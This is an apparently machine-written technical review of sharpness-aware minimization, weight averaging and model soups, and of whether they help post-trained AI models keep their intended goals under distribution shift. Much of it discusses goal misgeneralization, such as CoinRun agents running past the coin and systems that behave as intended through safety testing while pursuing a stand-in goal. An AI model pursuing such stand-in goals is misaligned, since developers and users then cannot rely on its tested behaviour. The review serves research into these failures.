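# Flat minima, weight averaging and the generalization of values in post-trained AI models

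## The question and the ideas it rests on

Neural networks often keep their accuracy better when the data change if they sit in wide, flat regions of the training loss or are made by averaging the weights of several networks. It is much less clear whether such networks also keep their aims better.

The question matters most for post-training, which developers use after general pretraining to shape how a model behaves (fine-tuning on examples, training on people's preferences, reinforcement learning). Developers can test a post-trained model in only so many situations, and they want its aims to carry over to the rest. Flatness and averaging would be attractive tools for this because they need no extra data. But a method that preserves only skill could do harm, because it would make a model with the wrong aim better at pursuing it.

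### Loss and sharpness

A neural network computes its output from an input and many adjustable numbers called weights. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. If the loss is pictured as the height of the ground at each point, training moves downhill.

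Large networks have many low points. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, start from the observation that several of these may have similar training loss and still perform quite differently on new data. Something other than the loss has to tell them apart, and one old candidate is the shape of the surrounding ground. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Sharpness puts a number on this:

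sharpness(θ) = max L(θ + ε) − L(θ), over all changes ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here θ is the setting of the weights, L is the loss, ε is a change to all the weights at once, and ρ is the maximum length of that change. A toy network with one weight w and loss L = ½aw² has its lowest loss at w = 0. With ρ = 0.1, the worst allowed change from that minimum moves w to 0.1 or −0.1, where the loss is ½ × a × 0.01. The sharpness is therefore 0.005 for a = 1 and 0.5 for a = 100. The loss at the minimum is zero in both cases, so a developer who looked only at training loss would see no difference.

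The usual explanation of why flatness should help is that the loss surface for new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training surface. If the shift is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.005 in the wide valley and by 0.5 in the narrow one. Foret and colleagues also prove a bound: the loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within radius ρ, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ. Their proof assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover distribution shift, meaning a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in later. The question about aims arises under distribution shift.

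### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is the training method that Foret and colleagues built on this measure. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights; SAM lowers it at the worst nearby point. Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give one update in three steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights θ and climb a distance ρ in that direction: ε̂ = ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖. This is an estimate of the worst nearby point, from a single uphill step.
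2. Compute the gradient again at the higher point, θ + ε̂.
3. Go back to the original weights and apply the second gradient there: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ε̂), where η is the learning rate, or step size.

To see the effect in the toy valleys, suppose w starts almost at the bottom, at 0.001, with η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1. In the wide valley (a = 1), the gradient at the higher point is 0.101, and the update moves w by about 0.001, so it stays near the bottom. In the narrow valley (a = 100), the gradient is 10.1, and the update moves w to about −0.1. The next update moves it to about 0.1, and it keeps swinging between the two, at a loss of about 0.5. Ordinary gradient descent would have settled at the bottom of either valley. A real landscape has many valleys and many dimensions, but the intuition still applies that SAM makes narrow places hard to stay in. Each update requires two gradient computations,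 which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

### Weight averaging and basins

Weight averaging is simpler. It takes several settings of the weights and computes their mean, weight by weight.

The weights being averaged may come from a single training run. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces this idea to work by Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues revived it for deep networks in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), calling it stochastic weight averaging. They take a fully or nearly trained network and continue training it with a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving. They save a copy of the weights at regular intervals and average the copies to get the final model. When they plotted the loss around such copies for an image classifier, the copies lay near the edge of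 a region of good solutions, and the mean lay closer to the centre, where the loss was flatter.

High-dimensional geometry suggests why. If noise scatters the weights around a centre in many independent directions, nearly every sample is about the same distance from that centre, as if on the surface of a sphere. The mean of the samples lies in the middle, which training almost never reaches. The averaged network often had slightly higher training loss than the ordinary one but lower error on test images.

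Averaging also works across separate runs. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned one pretrained model many times, varying settings such as the learning rate and the random seed, and averaged the results:

θ_soup = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

Running the soup takes no more compute than running a single model. In their preferred "greedy" recipe, they rank the fine-tuned models by accuracy on held-out examples, then add each in turn, keeping it only if the soup's accuracy does not fall. Because the recipe selects only on accuracy, it gives no basis for choosing between two models that have different aims but give the same answers on those examples.

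The midpoint between two good settings of a network's weights is often a bad one, so it is a little surprising that soups work. They depend on the settings sharing a basin, a connected region of weight space where loss is low. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) describes a test for this, which evaluates the network along the straight line between two settings, at (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂ as λ goes from 0 to 1, and looks for a barrier, a stretch where performance drops. Pairs of networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights generally showed no barrier, while pairs trained from scratch showed clear ones, even when both started from the same random weights.

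The test measures performance on one set of data. Two models with different aims could both pass it if the data contain no case where those aims would lead to different answers.

### Goal misgeneralization and the CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations that a trained system can keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Its main example uses CoinRun, a simple platform video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. In every level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

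They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct, since no training level rewarded reaching the end without the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The experimenters guessed that the agent had learned to go right, and they tested this against a rival guess, that it had learned to go to the wall. They made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. In the same training run, the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different stand-in for the coin. Its estimates peaked just in front of the wall, and the presence of a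 coin made no discernible difference to them.

The failure was also easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. They counted capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching the coin or the end of the level, separately from goal failures, in which it misses the coin but reaches the end. Goal failures fell sharply when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, and fell further as that share rose. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

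Both groups repaired the goal by changing the data. Seeking flat minima and averaging weights leave the data unchanged, and can affect only which solution training reaches among the many that fit the data. Shah and colleagues write that when the data permit several goals, the inductive biases of the model and training method (their built-in leanings toward some solutions over others) make one goal more likely than another. They add that understanding those biases better might let developers favour the intended goal. A preference for flat regions is one such bias, but whether it favours the coin or the right-hand wall has to be tested.

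Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) stress that this can happen even when developers specify the goal perfectly, and that the system may behave as intended throughout training and safety testing.

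### Scoring the goal apart from the skill

An ordinary score reflects both an agent's goal and its skill. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy with no learning, which only moved or jumped to the right, got it in 55.50%. The researchers thought the remaining 3.63 points plausibly came from the trained agent's ability to avoid monsters, lava and dead ends. They also saw the agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. If an agent at a flatter minimum had scored 59% and one at a sharper minimum 55%, the whole difference could have come from avoiding monsters rather than from a better goal.

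A fall in the score is just as hard to interpret, because it can come from a failure of skill or a failure of goal. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which was a failure of skill. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the failure was one of goal. The agent still moved capably around the obstacles, but it followed the partner despite being able to observe the penalties, and did far worse than a random policy.

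Telling them apart takes a situation in which the intended goal and its stand-in call for different actions, and two separate records: whether the system acted competently, and which goal its actions served. For CoinRun with the coin moved, the possible outcomes look like this:

| What the agent does | Skill | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns off its route to fetch the coin | Kept | Intended |
| Runs past the coin to the right-hand end | Kept | Stand-in |
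| Touches the coin on its way right | Kept | Unclear from one run |
| Dies or gets stuck on the way | Lost | Unclear |

The last row makes training methods harder to compare. An agent that dies early reveals little about its goal, so a method that only keeps agents alive longer can raise the number of observed goal failures without changing the agents' goals.

Researchers usually have to construct such conflicts, because ordinary data may contain very few. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is ideal for the stand-in can do badly on the true goal there. Suppose total reward per level runs from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere then loses at most 0.01 of average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of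 the best possible score may produce that policy. Their theorem shows that this can happen but not how often, and in CoinRun 2% of levels were enough to make a large difference.

Language models show the same pattern. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with ten example dialogues in which it evaluated sums such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also did well with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" The user told it 6, and it correctly answered 8. Gopher could still do the arithmetic, but its behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The prompt didn't change the model's weights, so flatness could not have affected the result, but fine-tuning can produce a similar failure. Zhang and Bisk describe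 robots that learn to pick up the cream cheese in a particular scene and keep picking it up when told to pick up the butter. They call this instruction blindness, and in their physical trials they record whether the gripper touches the right object separately from whether the robot completes the task.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill in classifiers. Shah and colleagues interpret a network that labels any animal in snow as a wolf as having the goal of detecting snow. One could equally say that it never learned to recognize wolves. Like CoinRun, this case involves a correlation shift, in which a cue that matched the right answer in training stops matching it. It is weaker evidence about goals than CoinRun, because the network does not separately show skill when it makes the error.

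Here, a system's "values" are what its behaviour aims at, which is easiest to see when the intended goal conflicts with its stand-ins. The word implies nothing about inner life. Shah and colleagues count behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally or "desires" to pursue it. They do require that a little tuning would be enough to make the system achieve the intended goal in the new situation, since otherwise the failure is a lack of skill.

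Better skill can make a goal failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of a system that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that judges how good those results are. Improving the predictions would normally reduce incompetent behaviour in new situations. But if the judgements are systematically wrong, better predictions produce more competent plans toward the wrong end, so methods that usually help generalization may not improve the goal, and may do harm.

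## What flatness and averaging do for accuracy when the data change

The evidence that flat minima and weight averaging help comes from measurements of accuracy. In most of the experiments, a network labels images it did not train on, and the researchers count the correct labels.

### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar images

The early gains from weight averaging were on test images similar to the training images. Izmailov and colleagues tested stochastic weight averaging on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They took a 50-layer network that labelled 76.15% of test images correctly, trained it for ten more passes through the data and averaged the weights of copies saved along the way. The averaged network scored 76.97%, though some of that gain may come from the extra training, which the baseline did not get. On CIFAR-100, a set of smaller images in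 100 classes, three networks gained 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points with the total amount of training held fixed. The gain was largest when the learning rate stayed high throughout training. The individual copies then scored about 65%, and the network made by averaging their weights scored 81.7%.

Foret and colleagues also tested SAM on CIFAR-100, where one network's error was 12.8% with SAM and 16.1% with ordinary training. They let ordinary training run for up to twice as many passes over the data to make up for SAM's extra computation.

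Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) tested their weight-averaging method, SWAD, with DomainBed, a protocol that trains a network on several kinds of data and tests it on a kind it has never seen. One of their five benchmarks, PACS, has 9,991 images of seven classes, such as dogs and horses, in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The network trains on three styles and labels images in the fourth, and each style takes a turn as the unseen one. SWAD averages the weights from every training step, starting when the loss on held-out images in the training styles stops falling and ending when that loss begins to rise.

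Across the five benchmarks, SWAD labelled 66.9% of images from unseen domains correctly, compared with 65.6% for plain stochastic weight averaging, 64.5% for SAM and a previously published 63.3% for ordinary training. Cha and colleagues reran ordinary training with three times as many steps on the largest benchmark, and it reached 64.2%. SWAD beat this fairer baseline by 2.7 points and SAM by only 0.3.

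Higher accuracy on familiar images does not guarantee higher accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In a separate comparison on PACS, CutMix, which trains on images pieced together from others, raised accuracy on the training styles from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered it on the unseen style from 85.3% to 83.8%. SWAD raised both, to 97.7% and 87.1%.

Fine-tuning of pretrained models is closer to post-training. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, worked with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from the web. CLIP can label images "zero-shot", without any fine-tuning, by picking the class name that fits best. Fine-tuning on ImageNet made it better at ImageNet and worse at other images. Their remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

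θ = (1 − α)θ_pretrained + αθ_fine-tuned

They recommend α = 0.5 unless there is a reason to choose another value. In the model soups experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller version of CLIP 72 times with different settings. They then averaged the weights of either all 72 models (the uniform soup) or the five that the greedy recipe selected. Both experiments used the same five shifted test sets, which include photographs that an earlier network had mislabelled, sketches, paintings and sculptures.

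| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average over five shifted sets (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *WiSE-FT, larger CLIP* | | |
| Before fine-tuning | 76.2 | 73.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Equal average of the two | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| *Soups, smaller CLIP* | | |
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Greedy soup (five models) | 81.03 | 50.75 |
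| Uniform soup (all 72 models) | 79.97 | 51.45 |

The WiSE-FT average beat the fine-tuned model by 8.3 points on the shifted sets. Part of that gain probably came from recovering accuracy that fine-tuning had damaged, since the pretrained model was already good at these images. Recovery can't explain the whole gain, because the average also beat the pretrained model by 3.6 points. The soups don't include the pretrained model in their averages, and they still gained about three points over the best single model.

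The two best single models in the soups experiment differ by half a point on ImageNet and by four points on the shifted sets. In the WiSE-FT experiments, two learning rates gave scores 0.3 points apart on ImageNet and as much as 8 points apart on the shifted sets. Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide even to accuracy on shifted data, so developers should not expect to learn much from it about a model's aims.

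These are mostly diversity shifts, in which new kinds of input appear but the right answer still depends on the input in the same way. A sketch of a lemon should still be labeled a lemon, for example, so a network that labels more sketches correctly has become more competent. Cha and colleagues also ran one test closer to a correlation shift, the background challenge, which puts objects in front of misleading backgrounds. SWAD raised accuracy on that test from 8.7% to 11.8%, so the averaged network still mislabeled most of the images.

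### Where the gains are small or absent

Kaddour, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, compared SAM with averaging along a single run, using 42 tasks involving images, language and graphs (networks of linked items, such as interacting proteins). They left out tasks with a shift between domains because Cha and colleagues had covered those. Scores on each task's usual measure, such as accuracy, ranged from 0.46 points lower to 2.60 points higher than with ordinary training.

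The results depended heavily on the task. Averaging helped on 10 of 12 graph tasks, and SAM on fewer than half. On ten language tasks, SAM usually gave the best result, while averaging clearly raised the score on one and lowered it on four. Averaging also did little for Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Soups did slightly better on text. In preliminary experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, greedy soups of two small language models gained between 0 and 0.8 points on four classification tasks.

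Kaddour and colleagues also measured the maximum curvature of the loss, which is larger at sharper minima, for an image classifier on CIFAR-100 and a network that summarizes Python code.

| Training method | Image classifier: curvature | Change in accuracy (points) | Code summarizer: curvature | Change in F1 score (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 673 | – | 16.65 | – |
| Averaging | 265 | +1.62 | 16.79 | +0.83 |
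| SAM | 237 | +1.82 | 11.31 | +0.57 |
| SAM plus averaging | 117 | +2.24 | 9.96 | +1.10 |

For the image classifier, flatter minima consistently scored better. For the code summarizer, averaging did not make the minimum any flatter in its steepest direction, yet it improved the score at least as much as SAM did, so something else must have produced that gain.

Combining SAM with SWAD gave 65.5% accuracy on the five benchmarks, compared with 66.9% for SWAD alone, even though SAM plus averaging gave the flattest minima in both of Kaddour and colleagues' measurements. Cha and colleagues suspect that SAM leaves the model copies too similar to benefit fully from averaging. Diverse Weight Averaging, a later method, builds on that idea, and its developers reject flatness as the main explanation for why averaging helps.

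### The standard justification

The bound that Foret and colleagues prove for SAM is a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee that holds with high probability over the random choice of training data. It considers a cloud of weight settings around θ, made by adding random noise of size σ to each weight. For a loss between 0 and 1, the basic inequality is:

average test loss ≤ average training loss + √[(KL + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))]

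Both averages are over the cloud, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. KL measures how far the cloud is from a second cloud that was fixed before anyone saw the data. If both clouds have the same spread σ and their centres are a distance r apart, KL = r²/(2σ²).

A larger σ makes KL smaller, but it also spreads the cloud up the sides of the valley, which raises the average training loss. The loss rises more slowly around a flat minimum, so σ can be larger there. For example, suppose r = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 for the two toy valleys from earlier, which have curvatures of 1 and 100. With the best σ for each, the bound on the average test loss is about 0.05 in the wide valley and 0.21 in the narrow one.

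This is a real reason to prefer flat minima, but only if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Cha and colleagues extend the argument to new domains. Slightly simplified, their theorem reads:

loss on the new domain < worst training loss within radius γ + ½ × divergence + a sampling term

The divergence is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any one set of inputs. If 2% of the test images are of a kind that never occurs in training, and the rest match the training images, the divergence is 0.04 and adds 0.02 to the bound.

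But if training contains only photographs and the test contains only sketches, the divergence takes its maximum value of 2 and adds 1 to the bound. The loss in the theorem cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules out no possible loss. It therefore cannot explain SWAD's success on sketches, which must come from regularities in real images that the theorem leaves out.

The same thing would happen with CoinRun, where every training level had the coin at the right-hand end. The divergence also depends only on the data, so it is the same for an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right. The proof assumes that a single rule gives the correct label in every domain. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) derives a bound for a series of shifting domains, but the bound grows with the number of domains and with how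 far the best weights move between them.

### The same network, flat or sharp

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a more basic problem: the usual measures can give very different sharpness to two networks that behave identically. Their argument uses the ReLU, a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can change the measured sharpness without changing the network's outputs.

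The smallest example has one weight in each layer:

output = w₂ × ReLU(w₁x)

Suppose the only training example has x = 1 and a correct output of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Both w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 10, w₂ = 0.1 give the right answer. If the weights can move a total distance of 0.1, the worst change from the first setting raises the output to about 1.15 and the loss to about 0.01. From the second, moving w₂ from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the output and raises the loss to 0.5. The second setting has a hundredth of the first's curvature along w₁ and 100 times its curvature along w₂. The sharpness differs by a factor of nearly 50, even though the two networks give the same output for every input, including any shifted data.

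If sharpness can vary this much while behaviour stays fixed, a raw sharpness score cannot predict how a network will generalize, let alone what its goals are.

One reply is to measure sharpness with a limit on each weight's change as a fraction of that weight's size. Both settings in the example then have a sharpness of about 0.01, and rescaling no longer matters. This removes the artefact but doesn't show that the corrected measure predicts anything.

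Another reply is that training rarely produces such lopsided networks. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among the minima standard training finds, those that generalize well tend to be flatter. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls the counterexamples pathological and cites a large 2019 comparison by Jiang and colleagues, in which sharpness measures predicted generalization best among more than 40 candidates. But in a 2023 study of modern networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness may not correlate strongly with test accuracy.

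### Flattest networks that only memorize

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked whether, among all networks that fit the training data perfectly, the flattest ones generalize. Rescaling can turn a good network into a sharp copy, but that doesn't affect this question, because the copy is not among the flattest. They measured sharpness by how much small random weight changes raise the loss on average.

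Their task is simple enough for proofs. Each input is a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and the correct label is the product of the first two. The rest are distractions. They studied two-layer ReLU networks and found three different outcomes, depending on small details of the design:

- **No bias terms** (a bias is an adjustable number added to a neuron's input). With enough training data, all the flattest networks generalize. SAM found one in the experiments.
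- **With bias terms in the first layer.** Some of the flattest networks generalize perfectly and others only memorize. SAM failed to find one that generalized.
- **With a simplified form of layer normalization**, which rescales the first layer's outputs to a standard size. Some of the flattest networks again fail to generalize, but SAM found one that did.

A bias lets a network memorize its training examples. If each input is a list of 30 numbers, each either 1 or −1, then multiplying an input by itself, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives 30. Doing the same with two different inputs gives at most 28. A neuron that uses a training example as its weights and −29 as its bias therefore responds only to that example. A network with one such neuron per training example gets all of them right but outputs zero for every other input. With 100 training examples, it fails on all but 100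 of roughly a billion possible inputs. Wen and colleagues prove that a memorizing network of this kind can be as flat as any network that fits the data.

So flatness does not guarantee generalization even without distribution shift. The layer normalization result is odder because SAM found a network that generalizes, although minimizing sharpness alone could have produced one that doesn't. Something else about the algorithm must have led to the better network, and Wen and colleagues do not identify it. These results rule out flatness as a complete explanation of generalization, but they come from tiny networks on an artificial task, so they don't show how often large models end up in flat minima that generalize poorly.

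In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) challenge the link at larger scale. They found that networks often end up at sharper minima when trained with standard aids to generalization, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), altered copies of the training images, or even SAM. These sharper networks could match or beat flatter ones on accuracy, robustness and calibration (how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy). Their explanation is that sharpness depends partly on the function being learned, so a better function may need a sharper minimum.

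SWAD, soups and WiSE-FT still improved accuracy on unfamiliar images, and a developer who wants accuracy can use them without knowing why they work. The reason matters much more to someone who hopes these methods will give a model better aims. If flatness caused the gains, one could ask whether intended goals tend to be flatter than their stand-ins, but if the gains come from something else, such as averaging out unrelated mistakes, flatness may have no bearing on goals.

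### Fine-tuned language models

For language models, researchers haven't even settled which directions in weight space to test for flatness. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction made by multiplying two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical correction has about 65,000 adjustable numbers, against nearly 17 million in the full matrix. *Flat-LoRA* (2024) argues that the loss can look flat when only those 65,000 numbers vary, yet be sharp when all 17 million weights of the combined matrix vary. Its method adds random noise to the full weights at each training step while updating only the correction. Using random noise instead of SAM's search for the worst nearby point saves time and memory.

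Averaging also helps models that reason step by step. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that as a model is fine-tuned on worked solutions, it becomes more likely to be right on a single try, but its attempts become less varied. Averaging the weights of an early copy and a late one, as in WiSE-FT, kept much of the late copy's accuracy and the early copy's variety. After fine-tuning on a general reasoning dataset, the averaged model did better on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching higher single-try accuracy with less data than either copy.

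By 2026, averaging and SAM had both improved the accuracy of fine-tuned language models, though the gains varied by task and nobody had shown that flatness caused them. The reinforcement learning result is the most relevant to post-training, and it could help or harm, because a model that learns faster from a reward will also learn faster from a reward that favours the wrong goal.

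## Which errors averaging can cancel, and which it cannot

Averaging several networks can cancel mistakes that differ from one network to the next, but not a mistake they all make. It can therefore help with errors in learned goals only if separate training runs get those goals wrong in different ways.

### Splitting the error into four parts

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, derive a formula for this. Suppose a developer repeats a training procedure many times, changing only things like the random seed, the order of the data and the learning rate. Each run gives its own prediction f for an input whose correct answer is y. Let f̄ be the mean prediction over all the runs the procedure could produce. The derivation uses squared error and goes as follows:

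1. Start with one run. Its error, y − f, is the sum of y − f̄ and f̄ − f. Squaring the sum and averaging over runs leaves (y − f̄)², which is the squared bias, plus the mean of (f − f̄)², which is the variance. The cross term vanishes because f̄ − f averages to zero.
2. Now average the predictions of M runs. The expected prediction is still f̄, so the bias stays the same. The deviation from f̄ is now the sum of M individual deviations, divided by M. Squaring it gives M squares, each worth one variance on average, and M(M − 1) products of two different runs' deviations, each worth one covariance. Dividing by M² gives variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) × covariance.
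3. Finally, average the weights instead of the predictions. Close to the average weights θ̄, a network's output changes almost in proportion to the change in its weights. The M differences θₘ − θ̄ add up to zero, so their effects on the average prediction cancel. The network with averaged weights therefore predicts nearly what the M networks predict on average. The gap grows with the square of their distance from θ̄.

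Putting these together and averaging over test inputs gives:

expected error = bias² + variance/M + ((M − 1)/M) × covariance + distance term

The bias is the error of the mean prediction, and adding runs does not reduce it. The variance measures how widely the runs scatter, and the covariance measures how much two runs tend to err in the same direction. If each run has a variance of 1 and the runs are independent, the average of 20 runs has a variance of 0.05. If the covariance is 0.5 instead, the average has a variance of 0.525, and adding more runs cannot bring it below 0.5.

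Reducing the covariance tends to increase the distance term, because networks that make different mistakes usually have weights that are further apart. As a compromise, Ramé and colleagues averaged separate fine-tuning runs with different settings, but started every run from the same pretrained model. On the five DomainBed benchmarks, an average of 60 runs labelled 68.0% of images correctly, compared with 67.1% for averaging within a single run from the same starting point. When they let the settings vary too widely, or gave the final layers different starting weights, the average could do worse than the individual networks. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) also reports that averaging the weights of an ensemble's members generally gave a worse network than a single member.

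Post-training usually starts from one pretrained model, which keeps the runs' weights close together but also makes their mistakes more alike. *Weight Averaging at Small Budgets Confounds Formula-Labeled Pretraining in Microstructure-Property Regression* (2026) notes that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint tend to stay in one basin and gain little from averaging. But the soups of CLIP models gained about three points on shifted images.

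### Diversity shift and correlation shift

The size of each term depends on how the data change. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separate features that determine the label, such as the shape of an aeroplane, from features that don't, such as its colour. Some of the features that don't determine the label appear only in training or only in testing, and these create diversity shift. Others appear in both, but their relationship to the label changes, and these create correlation shift. If p describes the training data, q the test data and z a feature, the definitions are:

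diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features found in only one of the two

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) × Σ |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features found in both, with the sum running over labels y

Diversity shift and correlation shift both range from 0 to 1. For example, suppose half of all digits are red and half are green, in both training and testing. If colour matches the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing, the diversity shift is 0 and the correlation shift is 0.8.

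To estimate the shifts in real datasets, Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training images from test images, then analysed the features it had learned.

| Test data | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| ColoredMNIST (coloured digits) | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 0.06 | 0.21 |
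| ImageNet-V2 (a re-created ImageNet test set) | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The estimates are rough. For one medical dataset, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07, though the scale stops at 1. Still, the ImageNet rows are surprising. To a person, ImageNet-R looks like a diversity shift and ImageNet-V2 looks almost the same as the original ImageNet, but by this measure correlation shift is the larger part of both. Both are among the five datasets on which WiSE-FT and model soups did well, so averaging can apparently help under some correlation shifts.

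Ramé and colleagues connect correlation shift to bias. They assume that the mean prediction is nearly correct on inputs like those in training. When such an input appears in testing with a different correct answer, the bias is the difference between the old answer and the new one. Every well-trained run has learned the old answer, so averaging the runs doesn't reduce this bias.

Diversity shift increases the variance, because training constrains a network's predictions less on inputs unlike the training data. To show this, they treat a very wide network as a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data. If the training examples are all dissimilar to one another, the variance at a new input x is roughly:

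variance(x) = K(x, x) − Σ K(x, xᵢ)² / λ

Here K measures how similarly the network treats two inputs, the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ, and λ is the value of K for a training input paired with itself. With a single training example, and K(x, x) and λ both equal to 1, the variance is 0.19 for a new input whose similarity to that example is 0.9, and 0.99 for one whose similarity is 0.1. Averaging M independent runs divides both variances by M.

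This doesn't prove that variance is the largest term under diversity shift. The bias also includes the error of the mean prediction on inputs unlike any in training, which can be large. Pretraining may keep this error small by giving photographs and sketches similar internal representations, but that has to be checked case by case.

### A test with coloured digits

Ramé and colleagues tested averaging under correlation shift with ColoredMNIST, in which handwritten digits fall into two classes and each digit is red or green. Colour matches the class in 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in a third. In the hardest test, the network trains on the first two domains and labels images from the third. A network that used only colour would label 10% of them correctly.

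The researchers chose among networks trained with different settings either by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains or by accuracy on images from the test domain. The table includes published results for IRM and Fishr, two methods for finding cues that hold in every training domain.

| Method | Accuracy when chosen on training domains (%) | Accuracy when chosen on test domain (%) |
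| --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 10.3 | 21.5 |
| Average of 20 runs | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 58.5 |
| Fishr | 10.1 | 58.9 |

Averaging 20 runs gave the accuracy expected from a model that used only colour. None of the other methods did better without images from the test domain, so the failure is not specific to averaging. When such images were available, picking the best single network worked better than averaging all 20, because averaging mixes the few better networks with the rest. A developer who has examples in which a cue such as colour is misleading should probably use them to select or train models before trying averaging.

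### Why flatness does not explain the gains

Ramé and colleagues offer their decomposition as an alternative to the older explanation, flatness, and raise three objections to it. One is that, in the bound Cha and colleagues proved for new domains, a flatter minimum lowers the bound by the same amount whether or not the test images resemble the training images, and does not reduce the shift between training and test data.

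Another objection is that SAM finds flat minima but does worse than averaging on new domains. The researchers trained networks on three styles of image from the OfficeHome benchmark and tested them on the fourth, art. SAM's minima were at least as flat as those found by averaging weights along a training run, on both the training and the test images. But SAM labelled only 63.5% of the art images correctly, compared with 65.0% for averaging and 62.9% for ordinary training.

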